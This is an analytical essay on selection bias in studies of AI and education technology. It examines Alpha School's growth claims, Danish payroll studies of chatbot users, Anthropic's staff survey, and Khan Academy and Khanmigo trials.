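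Alpha's 2024–25 report has the figures needed for the second kind of calculation for kindergarten to eighth grade. In total, students gained about 1.7 times as many points as projected in maths and 1.5 times as many in reading. The projections are for whole grades, and projections for individual students might give somewhat different results. These gains are still large. In maths, every grade's growth was at or above the 93rd percentile for schools with similar starting scores.

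The origin of the 2.6 figure is also unclear. *Transforming Classrooms & Unlocking Potential with AI-Powered Mastery Learning*, a white paper on the 2023–24 school year from 2 Hour Learning, the company behind Alpha's model, reports 2.6 for the top two-thirds of students and "at least 2x" for the average student. If the top two-thirds are the students who grew fastest, leaving out the rest would raise the figure at any school. According to an Alpha parent's review published on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025), a claim that students at Alpha's school for gifted children grew five times faster than the norm was based on five students.

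Two other features of the test results may favour Alpha. The school gives students large prizes for doing well on the tests, as Piper notes, while most of the children whose scores set the national norms had less reason to try hard. Growth figures include only students who took both tests, so they would omit a child who left mid-year because the program was too stressful.

### Can selection explain fast growth?

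Alpha's defenders argue that selection can explain high scores but not fast growth. One parent, commenting on Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, a teacher's analysis, described a daughter who started the year at the 97th percentile in maths. She gained 17 points by winter, while a typical child with her starting score gained 7. The parent argued that selection might explain her starting score, but not why she improved at twice the rate of other children who started there. Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says*, an analysis that the AI models Gemini and Claude wrote from the school's data, makes the same argument and notes that the growth percentiles already account for starting scores.

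Comparing children with the same starting score removes much of the selection on starting level, but those children may still be learning at different speeds. A child who reached the 97th percentile by age eight has usually been learning faster than other children for years, and may have parents who will keep helping. Five Twelve Thirteen, written by a teacher, suggests comparing the growth of Alpha's students with their own growth before they joined.

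Luck on the first test can also inflate a selective school's growth multiple. In an invented example, two eighth graders both score 240 in autumn, one in an ordinary class that averages 220 and the other in a selective class that averages 240. The first child's score is more likely to include some good luck, which will probably not recur in spring. If both children learn 3 points' worth of maths, the first might appear to gain 2 and the second 3. National norms for high scorers come largely from children like the first, so the second would have a growth multiple of 1.5 even if the two schools taught equally well.

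Other evidence suggests that Alpha does speed up learning, but not mainly through its software. The parent who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review had three children use IXL, the program that then provided most of Alpha's lessons, at home for the summer before they enrolled. Every session was a fight. Once they were at school, where lessons earned tokens they could exchange for prizes, the same children asked to do extra lessons at the park. Differences between families can't explain this change, but the comparison covers only three children and measures their enthusiasm, not their test scores. Alpha's pilot for homeschoolers used the same software without the guides and prizes, and its students grew at about the normal rate. Five Twelve Thirteen also found that Alpha's growth multiples barely changed after the school replaced most of its software with TimeBack, a new AI platform that cost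 more than $100 million. A rough average for 2025–26 was 2.5 in maths and 2.8 in reading, compared with 2.6 the year before.

Alpha's growth could come from having one guide for every five students, the prizes, ambitious classmates or the choice of students, among other things. Outsiders can't separate these explanations with the data Alpha has published. Libby Hills, who runs the education research firm EdTechnical, says in Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?* that the results are self-reported, cover part of a school year and adjust only for autumn scores. Alpha has defended its methods and, in a CNN report that KRDO carried, called its outside critics "people unfamiliar with Alpha’s approach".

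In October 2026, *The New York Times* published an analysis of test data that Alpha had given it. *The future of education isn't here* (Riley, 2026) quotes its finding that only 42% of students had doubled the expected growth in both maths and reading. About half of the students from kindergarten to eighth grade missed the goal in maths, and about one in five missed it in reading. Among students who started at or below the national median in maths, 37% met the goal.

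An average multiple of 2.6 is possible even if most students miss the goal, because a few very large multiples can pull up the average. The 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar students at other schools double their expected growth. Some do, especially in grades where doubling it takes only a few extra points. The weaker results for low scorers may mean that Alpha's model suits them less, in which case the school's average would overstate what the model could do for a typical public school. But low scorers also tend to have higher growth norms, so they need to gain more points to double their expected growth.

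### Opening the model to everyone

Unbound Academy gave Alpha's founders a chance to try their model without most of the filters. Arizona approved the free, fully online charter school in December 2024, and it opened in autumn 2025 for grades 4 to 8. It accepts all eligible applicants and doesn't ask for test scores or transcripts. Its charter application named Price as board president and described the same two hours of adaptive lessons. When an interviewer asked Price about selection effects at Alpha, she pointed to the new free schools.

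The application set a first-year target of closing about half the gap between students' expected scores and an eventual goal of 90% proficiency, and cited the results of affiliated schools to justify it. Meyer found the actual results in a slideshow for the school's board. The table shows the percentage of students who were proficient on the state test.

| | Expected before the school opened | First-year target | First-year result | Arizona average |
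|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

Meyer concludes that it is far harder to make successful students than to select them. The results show that Alpha's private-school record was a poor predictor of what would happen at Unbound. They are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't work, because the comparison with Arizona's average also has selection problems.

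The most important missing information is how far behind Unbound's students were when they started. Meyer acknowledges that they may have been much further behind than the application assumed. A free online school may attract children who were struggling or unhappy elsewhere, and parents quoted on Unbound's website also mention frequent travel and a son who trains for sport five days a week. If such students would have scored below the state average anyway, selection makes the school look worse than it is. Unbound advertises that its students learn 2.8 times faster than the national average on MAP Growth. It would be very surprising if a group that began with 34% proficient in maths learned at that rate and ended with 10%. Either the students started far behind, or the MAP figure is a poor guide to state test results.

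Unbound and Alpha differ in more than admissions. Unbound is a virtual school, and Jacobs notes in *Alpha reality check* that virtual schools have a very poor academic record compared with schools that have buildings. Unbound's students do their afternoon projects on a screen, while Alpha's do theirs with friends on a climbing wall or in a workshop. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, the company's charter schools have about 20 students per guide, four times as many as Alpha. The gap between the two schools therefore combines the effects of admissions, staffing and online teaching, and the data cover only a first year, when many new schools struggle. Meyer works for Amplify, which sells school curricula, though the post has a disclaimer that the views are only Meyer's own. The proficiency figures come from Unbound itself.

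### A lottery for Alpha's model

If a free campus that used Alpha's model had more applicants than places, researchers could study it with the lottery methods used for Boston's charter schools. They would need a test for which neither lottery winners nor losers receive prizes, and they should report gains in points or SD instead of multiples. If earlier scores explain half of the variation in later ones, about 200 winners and 200 losers would be enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 SD. Boston's charter middle schools had larger effects than that in maths after one year.

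The result would measure the whole package of software, guides, prizes and workshops. A separate trial would have to test the software alone.

No lottery study of Alpha's model appears to have begun. Unbound takes everyone who is eligible, so it has no lottery losers to follow. Other free campuses have been hard to open because several states have rejected Alpha's charter applications. Texas, whose state board had approved most charter applications over the previous decade, rejected Alpha's in 2025, according to *Texas rejected an AI-driven school’s bid to open a charter* (Churchill, 2026).

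Alpha's software has spread faster than its free schools. Arshad reports that more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina now use it, and Houston's school district is piloting it at two elementary schools. Superintendent Mike Miles has said that students spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities. The Houston pilot also selects its students. Axios reports that it takes those who score above 60% on reading and maths assessments, so comparing them with their classmates would favour the software from the start. The district could still run a fair test by drawing lots among those who qualify and giving half of them the software a year later than the rest.

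## Workers and firms that adopt AI first

Firms choose whether to buy AI, and many workers start using chatbots without asking anyone. Few workplaces have someone deciding who may use AI, as Alpha's admissions staff do. Early adopters still differ from other firms and workers, and researchers can check how much they already differed before the tools existed, because statistical offices hold records from that time.

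### Firms that were already growing

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI, robots and three other technologies between 2016 and 2018. Only 3.2% had used AI, but among the largest 1% of firms in each industry the share was 5.5%. AI might have made those firms large, or large firms might find it easier to adopt. To find out, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues traced the surveyed firms' workplaces back to 1978 in *Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023).

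Firms that used AI already had larger, faster-growing workplaces than others in the same industry decades before AI became widely available. The clearest figures are for robots. Among workplaces that opened between 1977 and 1984, those of later robot users started out 24.3% larger than the rest and expanded their employment by 11.1% more over roughly the next 14 years. Most American firms that adopted robots did so after that, in the late 1990s and 2000s.

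From 1978 to 1998, before most of them had robots, the workplaces of firms that later used robots grew 0.8% a year faster than those of other firms. The same workplaces' lead shrank to 0.4% a year from 1999 to 2018, as robots spread. Comparing firms only in the later period could therefore make robots appear to have caused the faster growth. AI users' lead in growth didn't widen either, but AI adoption was concentrated in 2016–2018 and the data stop in 2018, which leaves very little time for an effect. The survey also didn't record the year each firm adopted.

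Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, studied about 9,000 French firms with at least ten employees. AI users were more productive on average in 2018. They were also more likely to employ computer specialists, have fast broadband and run several kinds of business software. Once the researchers controlled for these assets and for past productivity, AI users as a group no longer had a productivity advantage.

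The exception was firms that built their own AI systems, which stayed ahead even in a statistical model meant to account for hidden reasons for adopting AI. This may be a real effect of AI, though firms with the talent to build such systems are probably unusual in ways that don't show up on a balance sheet. The estimates could also be too low if some firms had already gained from AI before 2018, because controlling for past productivity would remove part of that gain.

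Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Calvino and Fontanelli cite work by Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms that invested in AI skills later increased their sales and employment, although those firms were already larger and richer in cash.

### Workers and students who start early

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about a year after ChatGPT came out. Women and lower earners were less likely to use it, while younger and less experienced workers had taken it up faster. These differences can bias comparisons of users' and non-users' pay in opposite directions. If researchers don't adjust for age, ChatGPT will look worse because its users are younger. If they adjust for age but not for earlier pay, it will look better because its users already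 earned more.

Male and female students also use AI at different rates, but which group uses it more varies by country. *Shaping the future of medical education* reports that 55.3% of male and 35.0% of female medical students in Sudan used ChatGPT. It cites a study from the United Arab Emirates with a similar gap and one from Malaysia in which women knew more about AI tools and used them more than men did. Using the Sudanese figures to correct a Malaysian study for gender differences in adoption would make it less accurate.

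### Time savings that users report

Companies that sell AI tools often advertise the time their users say they save. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about time savings in a second survey at the end of 2024 and published the results in a 2026 paper. Among workers who had used chatbots for work, 76% reported saving some time, and 16% reported saving more than an hour on the days they used them.

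Many users open a chatbot only once a week or less, so the researchers combined time saved with frequency of use. They counted "15–60 minutes" as 37.5 minutes, for example, so someone who saves that much once a week saves 7.5 minutes per working day, or 1.6% of an eight-hour day. On average, users saved about 3% of their working hours. The figure was 6.1% for marketing professionals, 5.6% for software developers and 0.7% for teachers. About 60% of respondents had used chatbots at work, so if the others saved nothing, the average across all respondents was about 1.8%.

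Users also tend to be the people who gain most. Suppose four workers would save 60, 40, 20 and 10 minutes a week with a chatbot, but learning to use it and checking its output takes each of them effort equivalent to 30 minutes a week. The first two adopt it and report an average saving of 50 minutes. If everyone used it, the average would be 32.5. If the employer then offers training that cuts the effort to 15 minutes, the third worker starts using the chatbot too. The average reported by users falls from 50 to 40 minutes, although nobody saves less than before and the total saving rises from 100 to 120.

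Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, use a model of this kind to interpret their survey. Where employers encouraged chatbot use without providing training or a company chatbot, 76% of workers had tried one, compared with 41% where employers did nothing. Under the model, the extra users should have lowered the average benefit. Instead, users in the encouraged group were about 9 percentage points more likely to report saving time. Encouragement may have made the tools more useful, or people who feel encouraged may give more positive answers. When the researchers used coworkers' reports of encouragement instead of the worker's own, the estimated effect of encouragement on reported time savings fell by half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

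### A developer measures its own staff

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. The company had surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. The survey compared August 2025 with a year earlier, and the transcript analysis compared it with February 2025.

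| Measure | Source | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work in which staff used Claude | Survey | 28% | 59% |
| Productivity boost from Claude | Survey | 20% | 50% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, on average | Transcripts | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Share of Claude Code use that built new features | Transcripts | 14.3% | 36.9% |

The 50% boost is the average of respondents' estimates for their own work. Anthropic (2025) recruited 68 of them through posts on internal message channels, which people who care about Claude were probably more likely to answer. It also messaged 207 people in 20 teams, and 64 (31%) replied. If those who replied averaged a 50% boost and those who didn't would have averaged 20%, the average for everyone messaged would be about 29%. Nobody knows the real figure for the people who didn't reply, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sample probably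 favours people with strong opinions.

The answers may also be inaccurate. The *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic's questionnaire, begins with the respondent's name, and few employees would want to tell their employer, under their own name, that its main product doesn't help them. Staff also had to remember how much they had used AI a year earlier. Even an honest respondent with a perfect memory would have to guess how much they would have produced that month without Claude. Anthropic itself cites a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

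Anthropic's engineers said they gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept for themselves the kinds of task on which AI had done badly in METR's trial. Anthropic can reasonably reply that choosing tasks well is part of using a tool well, so a trial that ignores this skill could understate the benefit. But their choice of tasks also makes the 50% figure harder to apply elsewhere, because a company whose work is mostly the kind they kept would gain less.

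Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building nice-to-have dashboards, would not have happened without it. This work has some value, but presumably not enough to justify the hours it would have taken by hand. Counting all those hours as savings therefore overstates the gain.

The same problem affects estimates from transcripts. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code. METR warns that the resulting figure probably overstates the total gain, partly because the transcripts leave out everything people did without AI. For example, someone who spends 20 hours a week on tasks that AI makes three times as fast and 20 hours on tasks done without it gets through 80 hours'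 worth of work in 40 hours. Their overall speedup is twofold, but an estimate from the transcripts alone would be threefold. METR staff also specialize in the tasks they usually do, so without AI they would often have finished them faster than the engineer in the estimate.

Anthropic's other measure of output, merged pull requests (changes to the code that the company accepted) per engineer per day, doesn't depend on memory. It rose by 67% when the company adopted Claude Code across its engineering organization. The measure also covers engineers who didn't answer the survey, so it is the study's best evidence that output changed. But there was no comparison group, so the 67% includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Engineers who can write code quickly may also split it into more, smaller pull requests.

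The study is more reliable on how people at one company work with AI. In the interviews, engineers explain why they hand over some tasks and keep others, and the transcripts show Claude Code doing longer stretches of work unaided. Anthropic sampled transcripts from each period, so it can tell that building new features took up a larger share of use, but not whether engineers built more features in total. The company says its findings probably don't apply to other organizations at present; its staff have early access to the newest tools. The 50% figure is also out of date, because the best models they had at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

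### Danish payroll records

For their 2024 survey, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including teachers, journalists, office clerks and software developers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces completed it. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

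Only about 22% of those invited ended up in the study, so the researchers tested whether chatbot enthusiasts were more likely to answer. They randomly offered people prizes of 1,000 to 10,000 kroner for taking part. The largest prize raised the response rate from 20% to about 23%, and the answers hardly changed. This is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how the many people who still didn't respond would have answered.

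In December 2024, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers didn't encourage it, and those who used chatbots without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both comparisons are between workers of similar age, sex, experience and occupation. Payroll records show that the chatbot users already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so these gaps aren't evidence that knowing how to use AI raised their pay.

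To separate old differences from new ones, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time among adopters with the change over the same period among non-adopters:

effect = (adopters' pay after − adopters' pay before) − (non-adopters' pay after − non-adopters' pay before)

Any advantage that stays constant, such as talent or a better degree, cancels out. The method assumes that without chatbots, both groups' pay would have changed by the same amount. The researchers compared pay from January 2021 onwards, so they could check whether this had been true before ChatGPT. Adopters' pay had been rising slightly faster. After adjusting for that trend, the researchers estimated an effect on earnings close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Results for hours worked were similar. They found no detectable effect on pay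 among daily users, people who had started by late 2023 or those who reported saving more than an hour a day.

Workers still decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and someone expecting a promotion might start using one for that reason. The researchers therefore also compared all workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with all other workers, whether or not they used one, which resembles comparing lottery winners with losers. Encouragement was associated with a 36-percentage-point increase in the share of workers who had used a chatbot, but with no detectable difference in how pay changed. This check is less precise than the main comparison because any pay difference must be divided by 0.36 to estimate the effect on workers whom encouragement led to use chatbots. If encouraged workers' pay had risen by an extra 1%, the estimated effect would be about 2.8%.

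Firms chose whether to encourage chatbot use, and those that encouraged it were somewhat younger and more productive. But firm age, size, productivity and private ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Similar firms had often chosen different policies, which makes the comparison more believable.

The same approach can help test whether AI is already replacing young workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the Danish occupations, as it had in the United States, but it didn't fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The researchers calculated that adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of the 0.6-point drop in young workers' share of jobs. This comparison would miss firms that hadn't yet adopted AI but stopped hiring because they expected it to replace people.

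Chatbot users did become more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But most of those other workers had not changed occupation, and people often change jobs to earn more, so the 12 points combine any effect of chatbots with the usual gains from switching. Changing occupation may also lead people to use chatbots, because newcomers to a job have more to learn.

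The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 1%. The March 2026 version rules out only effects larger than 2% and gives more attention to how work is changing. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative said the tools had brought them entirely new tasks, and the share was roughly twice as high among users whose employers had.

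### Struggling users, small gains and early data

Early adopters may be the people who most need help, in which case comparing them with other workers would hide a real benefit. Some evidence supports this. Younger and less experienced Danes took up ChatGPT faster. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* found modestly higher rates of AI-assisted writing in consumer complaints from less-educated areas of the United States. It also found many AI-assisted job postings from small, young firms, perhaps because a free chatbot doesn't require a data department. Acemoglu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for earlier AI.

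The Danish method accounts for adopters who had been behind for years, but not for those who were just starting to fall behind. If workers turned to chatbots just as their careers stalled, their pay would have dropped without the tools, so an estimate of zero could hide a benefit. There is little sign of this in the records, since adopters' pay had been rising slightly faster than other workers' pay before ChatGPT arrived.

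It is also uncertain whether inexperienced workers gain most from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite experiments in which chatbots helped less experienced workers more. But *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* cites research finding that entry-level developers use AI most often while senior developers benefit more. If so, the average effect on the most frequent users would understate the benefit to senior developers.

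A stronger objection is that the gains may be too small to detect in pay. If users produce 3% more and employers pass on a third of that, pay would rise by 1%, which the Danish study can't distinguish from zero. Employers may keep the gains, and workers may accept the same pay for easier work. Centralized pay agreements cover most Danish teachers, so a teacher who marks essays faster won't earn more. But the study also found no pay effects among software developers and marketing staff. The researchers' data on firms' revenue ended in 2022, so they couldn't test whether adopting firms produced more, and their results are much better evidence about pay and hours than about productivity.

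The Danish records may also end too early to show AI's effects. They stop in December 2024, so they cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less unaided than the AI agents that many firms use now. Economists also describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology before it pays off. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved fitting chatbots into existing work, and another 35% involved checking AI output or keeping its use within the rules. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review from the American think tank Brookings, calls the evidence on AI's current effects on workers inconclusive.

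## Comparing people by how much they use a tool

Some schools and employers give a tool to everyone, so nobody has to choose whether to adopt it. People still differ in how much they use it, and companies often report results only for those who used it as recommended. Comparing heavy users with light users risks the same selection bias as comparing adopters with non-adopters.

Khan Academy, an American nonprofit, runs free online lessons and exercises. Its MAP Accelerator program uses a child's results on MAP Growth, the test behind Alpha School's growth figures, to choose maths practice at the right level. Khan Academy recommends at least 30 minutes of practice a week. In *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, who all work for Khan Academy, studied 181,359 students in grades 3 to 8 from 99 school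 districts that had the program in 2020–21. Students who reached 30 minutes a week grew 0.26 SD more in maths over the year than similar students who practised for less than 15 minutes.

| Weekly practice | Students | Share | Extra growth in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74,328 | 41% | not in the comparison |
| Under 15 minutes | 82,393 | 45% | 0 (baseline) |
| 15–29 minutes | 16,051 | 9% | 0.15 SD |
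| 30 minutes or more | 8,587 | 4.7% | 0.26 SD |

Suppose the program caused the whole 0.26 SD gain and did nothing for anyone else. The average gain across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 SD. Crediting the program with the middle group's 0.15 SD as well raises the average to about 0.03 SD. A district that bought the program expecting an average gain of 0.26 SD would overestimate its effect roughly tenfold, even if there were no selection bias.

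### Who reaches the recommended dose

The heavy users in Khan Academy's study were no richer than the other students. Slightly more of them attended high-poverty schools (56%, against 52% of all students), and 24% were in districts with many English learners, against 7% overall. But 57% of the variation in practice time came from differences between teachers, schools and districts. A child who practised a lot often had a teacher who set aside time for it, and such a teacher may also plan lessons better or follow up on missing homework. Comparing heavy and light users can therefore make the program look more effective than it is, even if the children did not choose how much to practise.

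Grimaldi and colleagues found signs of such differences in the students' reading scores. A maths program shouldn't do much for reading, but reading growth also rose with practice time. The researchers therefore subtracted one gap from the other:

effect = (heavy users' maths growth − light users' maths growth) − (heavy users' reading growth − light users' reading growth)

This subtraction leaves 0.26 SD. It removes the effect of anything that helps maths and reading equally, such as a parent who insists on homework, but not the effect of anything that helps only maths. If the heavy users had ordinary reading teachers but maths teachers good enough to raise maths scores by 0.10 SD without any software, then 0.10 of the 0.26 would come from the teachers. Grimaldi and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

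Other companies make similar claims. Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* lists gains of 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL, the program that once provided most of Alpha's lessons. These figures cover only students who used the software as its makers intended, a similarly small share according to the article. If that share were 5% and nobody else benefited, each program's average gain across all students would be about 0.01 SD.

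Heavy users differ from program to program. In Washington, DC, the students who used the maths program Zearn most were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from high-income areas, according to Education Next. Another Zearn study found that heavy users more often believed they could improve at maths. Its researchers concluded that the program had changed the students' attitude, but students who already believed this may have practised more.

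American rules on federal money for low-performing schools do little to discourage such claims. They require evidence from at least 300 students, but don't say what share of users those students must represent. A company with 10,000 users could reach that number with the 3% who use its product most.

### Patients who took their placebo

A famous medical example of the same problem is the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began in the 1960s. It randomly assigned men who had survived a heart attack to one of several drugs or a placebo. Among the men on clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, 15% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took fewer.

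The lower death rate among men who faithfully took their clofibrate isn't good evidence that the drug saves lives, because men who faithfully took their placebo also died less often than those who didn't (15% versus 28%). Counting everyone, whether or not they took their capsules, about 20% of the clofibrate group and 21% of the placebo group died, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The men who took their capsules may also have smoked less or followed their doctors' other advice. Other men may have stopped taking capsules because their health was failing. When the trial's researchers published these results in 1980, they adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, and a gap of about nine percentage points remained in the placebo group. In 2016 the epidemiologists Murray and Hernán reanalysed the data with methods that also account for changes in the men's health during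 the trial. The gap shrank to about 2.5 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Most of the nine-point gap therefore came from differences that the trial had recorded but the first analysis had not fully used.

Studies of heavy users of school maths software usually have no equivalent of the Coronary Drug Project's placebo group. Reading scores served a similar purpose in the Khan Academy study, and they also improved with greater use of the software.

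### Following the same students for several years

In 2021–22, only 5.5% of 329,957 students reached Khan Academy's recommended dose of practice. Khan Academy acknowledges in *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) that motivated students might both practise more and learn more. To try to account for this, its researchers compared 102,446 students with themselves a year earlier. Each extra hour of practice was associated with 0.018 SD of extra growth. An increase of 18 hours, about 30 minutes a week over a school year, predicted 0.33 SD, but fewer than 1% of students increased their practice that much. The average increase was 1.1 hours, which predicts 0.02 SD.

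Like the comparison of Danish workers' pay over time, this method removes steady differences between people but not changes that happen in the same year as the extra practice. For example, a child whose parents become worried about maths may start using Khan Academy more and also get a tutor.

A later study, which Bogdan Yamkovenko describes in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, addressed this problem by ignoring each child's own practice. For each child in a class of 30, the researchers used the average practice time of the other 29. They then checked whether a teacher's students did better in years when the class practised more. A new tutor for one child hardly affects that average, and a teacher who is always good would raise results whether the class practised more or less. The comparison could still mislead if a teacher's skill changed between years, for example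 because a training course improved all of their lessons. Yamkovenko, who works for Khan Academy, reports that changes in maths practice were not linked to reading scores this time, and that using the whole school's average gave essentially the same results.

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026) used three years of data on more than 200,000 students and found much smaller gains. A class that practised for 6.6 hours a year gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice, and the projected gain at the recommended 30 minutes a week was 0.085 SD. Part of the drop from 0.33 comes from a change of units. The earlier study measured growth against the spread of growth among students with the same starting score, which is narrower than the spread of test scores. If the spread of growth is half as wide, the 0.33 becomes about 0.17, still twice the later estimate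 for the same amount of practice.

The gains rose roughly in proportion to practice. In Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026), Emma Brunskill, who sits on a Khan Academy advisory board, says she had expected students to need a minimum amount of practice before the software helped. The idea that only 5% of students benefit is therefore too pessimistic. The typical student uses the program for a few hours a year and probably learns a little from it. Eames and colleagues also found that high achievers benefited most, partly because they practised more and got through more skills. This is selection on gains, so extra hours might do less for the students who now practise least.

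### Letting chance raise the amount of practice

Researchers can avoid comparing heavy users with light ones by randomly encouraging some people to use a tool more, then comparing everyone in the two groups, however much they used it. This gives an intention-to-treat effect, as in the charter-school lotteries. Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial in Arlington, Texas, during the 2021–22 school year, reported in *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*. They randomly gave half of 224 maths teachers a coach, who met them about weekly to help them build Khan Academy into their lessons. The teachers had volunteered, and about half of those eligible signed up.

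Across all 10,979 students in the trial, the gain on the state test was 0.03 to 0.04 SD, depending on the adjustments, and was not distinguishable from zero. In grades 3 to 6, where coached classes practised for about 35 minutes a week, the gain was 0.12 to 0.17 SD. In grades 7 and 8, where they practised for about 8 minutes a week, the estimates were negative but very uncertain. The younger classes also had more time for maths and a more flexible day, so practice time may not be the only reason for the difference between the grades.

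Comparing students by use in the Arlington data also gives a larger estimate than the trial did. Within coached classes in grades 4 to 6, students who practised for 25 to 50 minutes a week scored 0.38 SD higher than classmates who practised for less than five, after adjusting for the previous year's score and family background. That is two to three times the effect that the trial found for grades 3 to 6, at a similar average amount of practice. Students who practised for more than 50 minutes scored 0.65 SD higher. These advantages disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for how many skills students had mastered, so time on the program was partly a sign of who was making progress.

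A related problem arises when researchers convert the effect of an offer into an effect on users, because they have to decide who counts as a user. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried several definitions for grades 3 to 6, starting from the 0.12 effect of being offered a coach:

| Classes that count as treated | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Every class whose teacher was offered a coach | 0.12 SD |
| Teacher met the coach at least once | 0.13 SD |
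| Class averaged 20 minutes a week or more | 0.21 SD |
| Class averaged 35 minutes a week or more | 0.31 SD |

The test scores are the same in every row. A stricter definition makes the share of treated classes smaller, and dividing by a smaller share gives a larger effect. The larger effect is correct only if classes below the cut-off gained nothing. If a class that practised for 30 minutes a week learned something from it, the estimate in the last row counts that gain as part of the effect on classes above 35.

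The same researchers ran a short trial in Nashville that randomly assigned each student one of two topics to review on Khan Academy for about a week. Students did 0.22 SD better on the topic they had practised. Among the roughly one in five who completed all three exercises, the gain was 0.52 SD. Each student served as their own comparison, so general ability can't explain the larger gain, but the students who finished were probably also those the exercises helped most. Only 1,130 of the 3,183 eligible students took both tests.

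Khan Academy has combined the results of these two trials. Grimaldi, in *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, describes a gain of 0.12 to 0.22 SD from a year-long program in a randomized trial of nearly 11,000 students. The 0.22 comes from the one-week exercise in Nashville, and the 0.12 leaves out grades 7 and 8. Across all students in the year-long trial, the result was close to zero. The wording may have come from the abstract of the trials' paper, which gives the same range for both trials together. A summary by the research network J-PAL, *The Impact of Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning*, reports better results in one trial and mixed results in the other.

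More practice can still produce large gains in the right conditions. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krisakowski and Agarwal) reports a trial of organized, supervised Khan Academy sessions in India. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The supervisors also fixed technical problems and coordinated with teachers, so the gain came from the whole arrangement, not just the extra minutes.

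Using a tool more doesn't always help more. Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues (2023) randomly varied how much learning software replaced traditional homework. A small amount helped compared with none, but increasing it further made no difference or did harm. Comparing heavy and light users could easily miss this, because the most motivated students would tend to do well however much they used the software.

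### Students who rarely ask the AI tutor

In 2023, Khan Academy added Khanmigo, an AI tutor that runs on a large language model and gives students hints and questions instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, one or two of the three grades were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual sessions, which in most schools also included maths software.

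Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD per school year, and 0.08 in the second year, when they practised more. These figures count everyone who had ever been in the sessions, because students leave when their scores improve. If the program works, the students who remain are those it helped least, so counting only them would make it look worse than it is. Among students still in the sessions, those in the chosen grades had indeed started with lower scores than the comparison group.

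In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a third figure, 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing the second-year effect of 0.084 by 0.61, the average share of terms that students in the chosen grades spent in the sessions. Khan describes the result as the gain of students who stayed for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low didn't isolate those students. The figure estimates the effect of a full year's participation, which is reasonable to want to know, but it assumes that students got no benefit from the program after they left. If they kept some benefit, the effect of participating is smaller than 0.14. A district deciding whether to buy the program for its remedial classes should expect something nearer 0.06 to 0.08, because its students will also come and go.

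The trial provides little evidence that the AI tutor itself caused the gains. An hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD, similar to the 0.005 SD that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy without AI, though the trial's estimate has a wide margin of error. In the second year, 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 14% of exercise sessions and 17% of sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

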